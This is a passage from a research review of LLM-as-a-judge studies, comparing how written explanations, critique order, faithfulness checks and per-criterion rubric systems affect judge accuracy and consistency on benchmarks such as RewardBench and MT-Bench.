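The study measured this hardening in GPT-4o and Llama by the standard deviation of the verdict, with the options placed on a scale from 0 to 1. A 60/40 choice has a standard deviation of 0.49. Asking for an explanation lowered the standard deviation for both judges in every format. For pairwise choices on MT-Bench, Llama's average fell from 0.331 without an explanation to 0.186 with one. If every pair had the average standard deviation, that would be a move from 88/12 to 96/4. GPT-4o's average fell from 0.114 to 0.012, or from about 99/1 to near certainty, so it can't have had many 60/40 judgements even without an explanation.

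The effect on accuracy depended on the format. The table gives RewardBench accuracy using the mean.

| Judge | Single scores, reason | Single scores, no reason | Both scored together, reason | Both scored together, no reason | Choice, reason | Choice, no reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 87.1% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
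| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Removing the explanation raised the accuracy of single scores by an average of 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the judge's probability distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most likely score. Someone who checks only the most likely score would therefore miss most of the accuracy lost by asking for an explanation.

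The three small judges needed explanations when they had to choose between two answers. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% with an explanation to 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing. The paper recommends that large judges choose without explaining, but the results for its only large judge, GPT-4o, were mixed. It did better without explanations on RewardBench and worse on MT-Bench, scoring 85.9% without them and 87.3% with them.

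The study used one prompt per format and one explanation per verdict. Averaging over several sampled explanations should restore some of the lost spread, but it would take more compute.

### Rankings of six or seven answers

In the same study, GPT-4o also ranked six or seven answers at once. One prompt had it write out every pairwise preference (21 for seven answers) before giving the final order, while the other asked for the order directly.

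| Test set | Answers per question | Order after pairwise steps | Direct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 7 | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 83.7% | 86.8% |

The percentages are accuracies on pairs taken from the list, using the most likely order. Writing out the pairwise steps lowered accuracy on all three sets, although the direct order had more position bias. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because GPT-4o itself produced the reference verdicts, by comparing answers in pairs without explanations.

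For lists, the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in only two of nine comparisons and less accurate in six, although the paper's abstract says the mean outperforms there too. The mean had a lower squared error in all nine, so it gave better probabilities but not better orders.

The pairwise steps in this experiment were verdicts without reasons, so it doesn't test rankings explained in prose. A judge explaining a ranking would have more to justify than one comparing two answers. Calling the third answer thorough doesn't show that it belongs above the fourth, and a ranking of seven answers has six neighbouring pairs whose order needs a reason.

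### Judges that reason at length

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached a more favourable conclusion about written reasoning. They tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with the models' built-in "thinking" mode on and off. Thinking raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points at every size. The largest model's accuracy, at 4 billion parameters, rose from 79.1% to 89.7%.

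The 4-billion-parameter judge improved by only 1.0 point on ordinary chat questions, but by 18.7 points on the harder chat questions and 19.0 on the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jayarao and colleagues tested only pairwise choices by small judges, and the distribution study found that explanations help in that setting. On RewardBench's reasoning category, Llama's pairwise choices were 78.3% accurate with an explanation and 64.6% without. The distribution study's negative results are mainly for single scores, which Jayarao and colleagues didn't test.

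Qwen 3's developers also trained it to reason at length before answering, while the other judges wrote a short explanation on request. A judge that reasons at length can consider both answers and revise its choice, whereas a two-sentence explanation may commit the judge to one answer in the first few words. Jayarao and colleagues also recorded sampled verdicts instead of probabilities, so their results wouldn't have shown any loss of useful spread in the probabilities.

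Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more robust. The researchers swapped the answers, attached irrelevant information or made the worse answer wordier, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. Thinking raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% in the swap test and from 73.9% to 83.5% in the wordiness test. The paper's figures include exceptions to its claim that thinking helped in every category. For example, when the prompt attributed an answer to "ChatGPT" or a "Human Expert", thinking lowered consistency on the harder chat questions from 85.7% to 83.7%.

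On safety questions, a written rubric helped the two larger judges more than thinking did. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking. A rubric can specify what counts as a proper refusal, which the judge may not infer by reasoning alone.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it. That supports the robustness result, though a consistent judge can still be wrong.

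### Reasons that follow the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, directly tested the order of critique and verdict, using single rubric criteria instead of comparisons. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. The reference was the majority verdict of three stronger models.

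Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient than putting a critique first did.

The researchers then used the verdicts to train two small models and evaluated them on four test sets. Verdicts given before the critique produced the best average result in 12 of 16 combinations. The advantage was clearest with the weaker judge, where one trained model scored 0.414 on ResearchQA with the verdict first and 0.371 with the critique first. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, six of the eight differences between the two orders were 0.004 or less.

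Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it, which could explain why writing the critique first makes verdicts worse. The models also did slightly better with a critique after the verdict than with none. Text written after a verdict can't influence it, so either the different instructions changed the verdicts or the difference is noise. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before it begins its answer, so even a verdict at the start of the answer may follow a good deal of reasoning.

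A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it. One would expect this if the judge were simply justifying a decision it had already made. A judge that chose the longer answer because of its length, and then praised its completeness, would pass the check.

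A reason written after the verdict also leaves out the judge's uncertainty. If a judge is split 60/40 between A and B and picks A, its explanation argues for A and doesn't record the split. The distribution study suggests having the judge write a separate reason for each possible verdict, which would at least give readers the arguments for both.

### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what produced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by keeping the texts fixed and changing information that shouldn't matter. Their judges compared two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from a traditional program that extracts sentences. The prompt hid the source labels, gave them correctly, swapped them, or added an official-looking badge with no meaning. In another condition, the judge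 saw swapped labels and then the correct ones.

Suppose a judge without labels picks a summary "because it covers the main findings". With a label saying that a language model wrote it, the judge picks the same summary "because of its natural style". The verdict hasn't changed, but the reason has followed the label. To measure such a shift, the researchers turned the two explanations into numerical vectors x and y and calculated

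$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

Tapwal and colleagues report substantial shifts towards the labels and badges, in explanations as well as verdicts. Wordier or more confident phrasing also swayed the judges. These results are good evidence that the judges' explanations depend partly on things other than the texts. The size of δ is harder to interpret, because two explanations of the same verdict can differ in wording even when the prompt is the same. Repeated runs without labels would show how much difference to expect.

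The paper also formally defines an explanation as faithful if, once the evidence is fixed, knowing the explanation doesn't change the probability of the verdict. This seems too strict. If a judge that favours A 60% of the time accurately explains why it favoured A on this occasion, reading the explanation raises the probability of A from 60% to nearly 100%. The researchers rely on the label experiments instead of testing this definition directly. Passing those experiments shows that a judge ignores labels, but its stated reasons could still be wrong in other ways.

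Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge write a short note on each criterion for each summary, quoting the source. The judge then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it cannot change, and the weighted scores determine the ranking. The researchers report that this made verdicts and explanations much more stable. The method stops a judge from inventing new reasons after it has chosen, but if the judge can see a label while it writes the notes, the label can bias them.

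Explanations are also hard to check for signs of bias, because a judge may mention a hint only to reject it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested how well models could find passages admitting that a hint influenced an answer, using human annotations as the reference. GPT-OSS-20B was right 80% of the time overall, but only 36% of the passages it flagged were real admissions. For GPT-4o, the figures were 87% and 80%.

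Asking another model whether the reasons are correct works even less well. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated other models' explanations of why a request had failed. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but the ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (an AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, close to chance).

Judges did much better when asked a more concrete question, whether changing exactly the facts that an explanation named would get the request approved. One judge, Luna, separated explanations with valid advice from the rest with an AUC of 0.97. These explanations were for refusals, not grades, but a similar test would suit a pairwise judge. If the judge's written reason for choosing B is that A recommends ice, one can delete that recommendation from A and see whether the verdict changes.

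### A winner for each criterion

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use a program to combine the judge's criterion-by-criterion results, so that the verdict has to follow from them. The judge lists the main differences between two answers, then writes weighted criteria to fit those differences. On each criterion it gives a score v from −2 (A is much worse) to +2 (A is much better), and the program calculates

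$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w is the weight of a criterion. In the burn example, suppose the weights are 5 for cooling, 3 for warning signs, 2 for the dressing, 1 for pain relief and 3 for avoiding ice. With scores of 0, +2, −2, +2 and −2, the total is −2 out of 14, or −0.14, and B wins narrowly. If the two answer orders give contradictory results, the system records "Same".

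The judge can't depart from its own grades here, whereas the judges that Feuer and colleagues studied did. But the judge writes the criteria after reading both answers, so it may have chosen them to suit an answer it already favoured. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

They tested several versions of the system with the same judge, Qwen3-235B. The table shows percentage agreement with the reference verdicts.

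| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| No list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Answers scored one at a time | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | not given | not given |
| Original guidelines | 85.4 | 74.6 | not given | not given |

The last row concerns the general guidelines that tell the judge how to write criteria. The researchers had refined these guidelines with an automated search that scored each version on about 2,000 human preferences. Going back to the original guidelines lowered performance more than dropping pairwise comparison did, so the content of the guidelines mattered at least as much as the format of the judgment.

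None of these versions asks the same judge for one overall choice with reasons. The results therefore support comparison over separate scoring, but they don't show that naming a winner on each criterion works better than making one overall choice with reasons. The researchers also used language-model judges to help identify labelling errors in the PPE data, which could favour a system built on such a judge.

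A model trained with the full system as its reward averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the system scored answers one at a time and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. More than two-thirds of the gain over the conventional reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark.

ResearchQA, the benchmark of research questions, uses a hybrid judge that adds rubric scores to direct choices. For each answer, Li and colleagues calculate

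$$S = 4(d_1 + d_2) + \sum_k c_k$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are 1 if the judge picks that answer in each of the two orders and 0 otherwise, and $c_k$ is the answer's coverage of rubric item k, from 0 to 4. The answer with the higher S wins. If the judge picks A both times, A gets 8 points, and B needs a lead of more than two fully covered items to overturn the choice. If the judge picks a different answer in each order, the rubric alone decides.

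The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, accuracy was 12.7 points below that figure without the rubric and 9.6 points below with it. The improvement might come entirely from pairs on which the direct judge changed its verdict when the order was reversed, which earned it half credit. If that happened on a fifth of the pairs, and the judge with the rubric picked the experts' choice in two-thirds of those, accuracy would rise by 0.2 × (2/3 − 1/2), or about 3.3 points.

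The hybrid judge doesn't name a winner on each item or explain its choice. It can also reward longer answers. When a research system's answers grew from 267 to 1,431 words, their average coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. Nagl's untested proposal for comparing answers with fixed reference answers would add a reason for every criterion.

### Separating the effect of reasons from alignment

None of these experiments varies both alignment and written reasons. The distribution study and the Qwen study used only aligned models, so they show how explanations affect an aligned judge but not whether alignment changes that effect. Alignment tends to make models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Writing a reason might increase that overconfidence, or the judge might already be so overconfident that a reason adds little, as with GPT-4o.

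To test this without relying on a base model to write a usable explanation, researchers could put the same prepared argument for A into the prompts of a base model and its aligned version, then measure each model's probability of choosing A. Suppose that probability is 60% for both models without the argument, and the argument raises it to 80% for the base model and 98% for the aligned model. Those are shifts of 1.0 and 3.5 in log-odds, so the argument would have influenced the aligned model about three and a half times as much. Repeating the test with an argument for the worse answer would show how easily each model can be moved toward a mistake.
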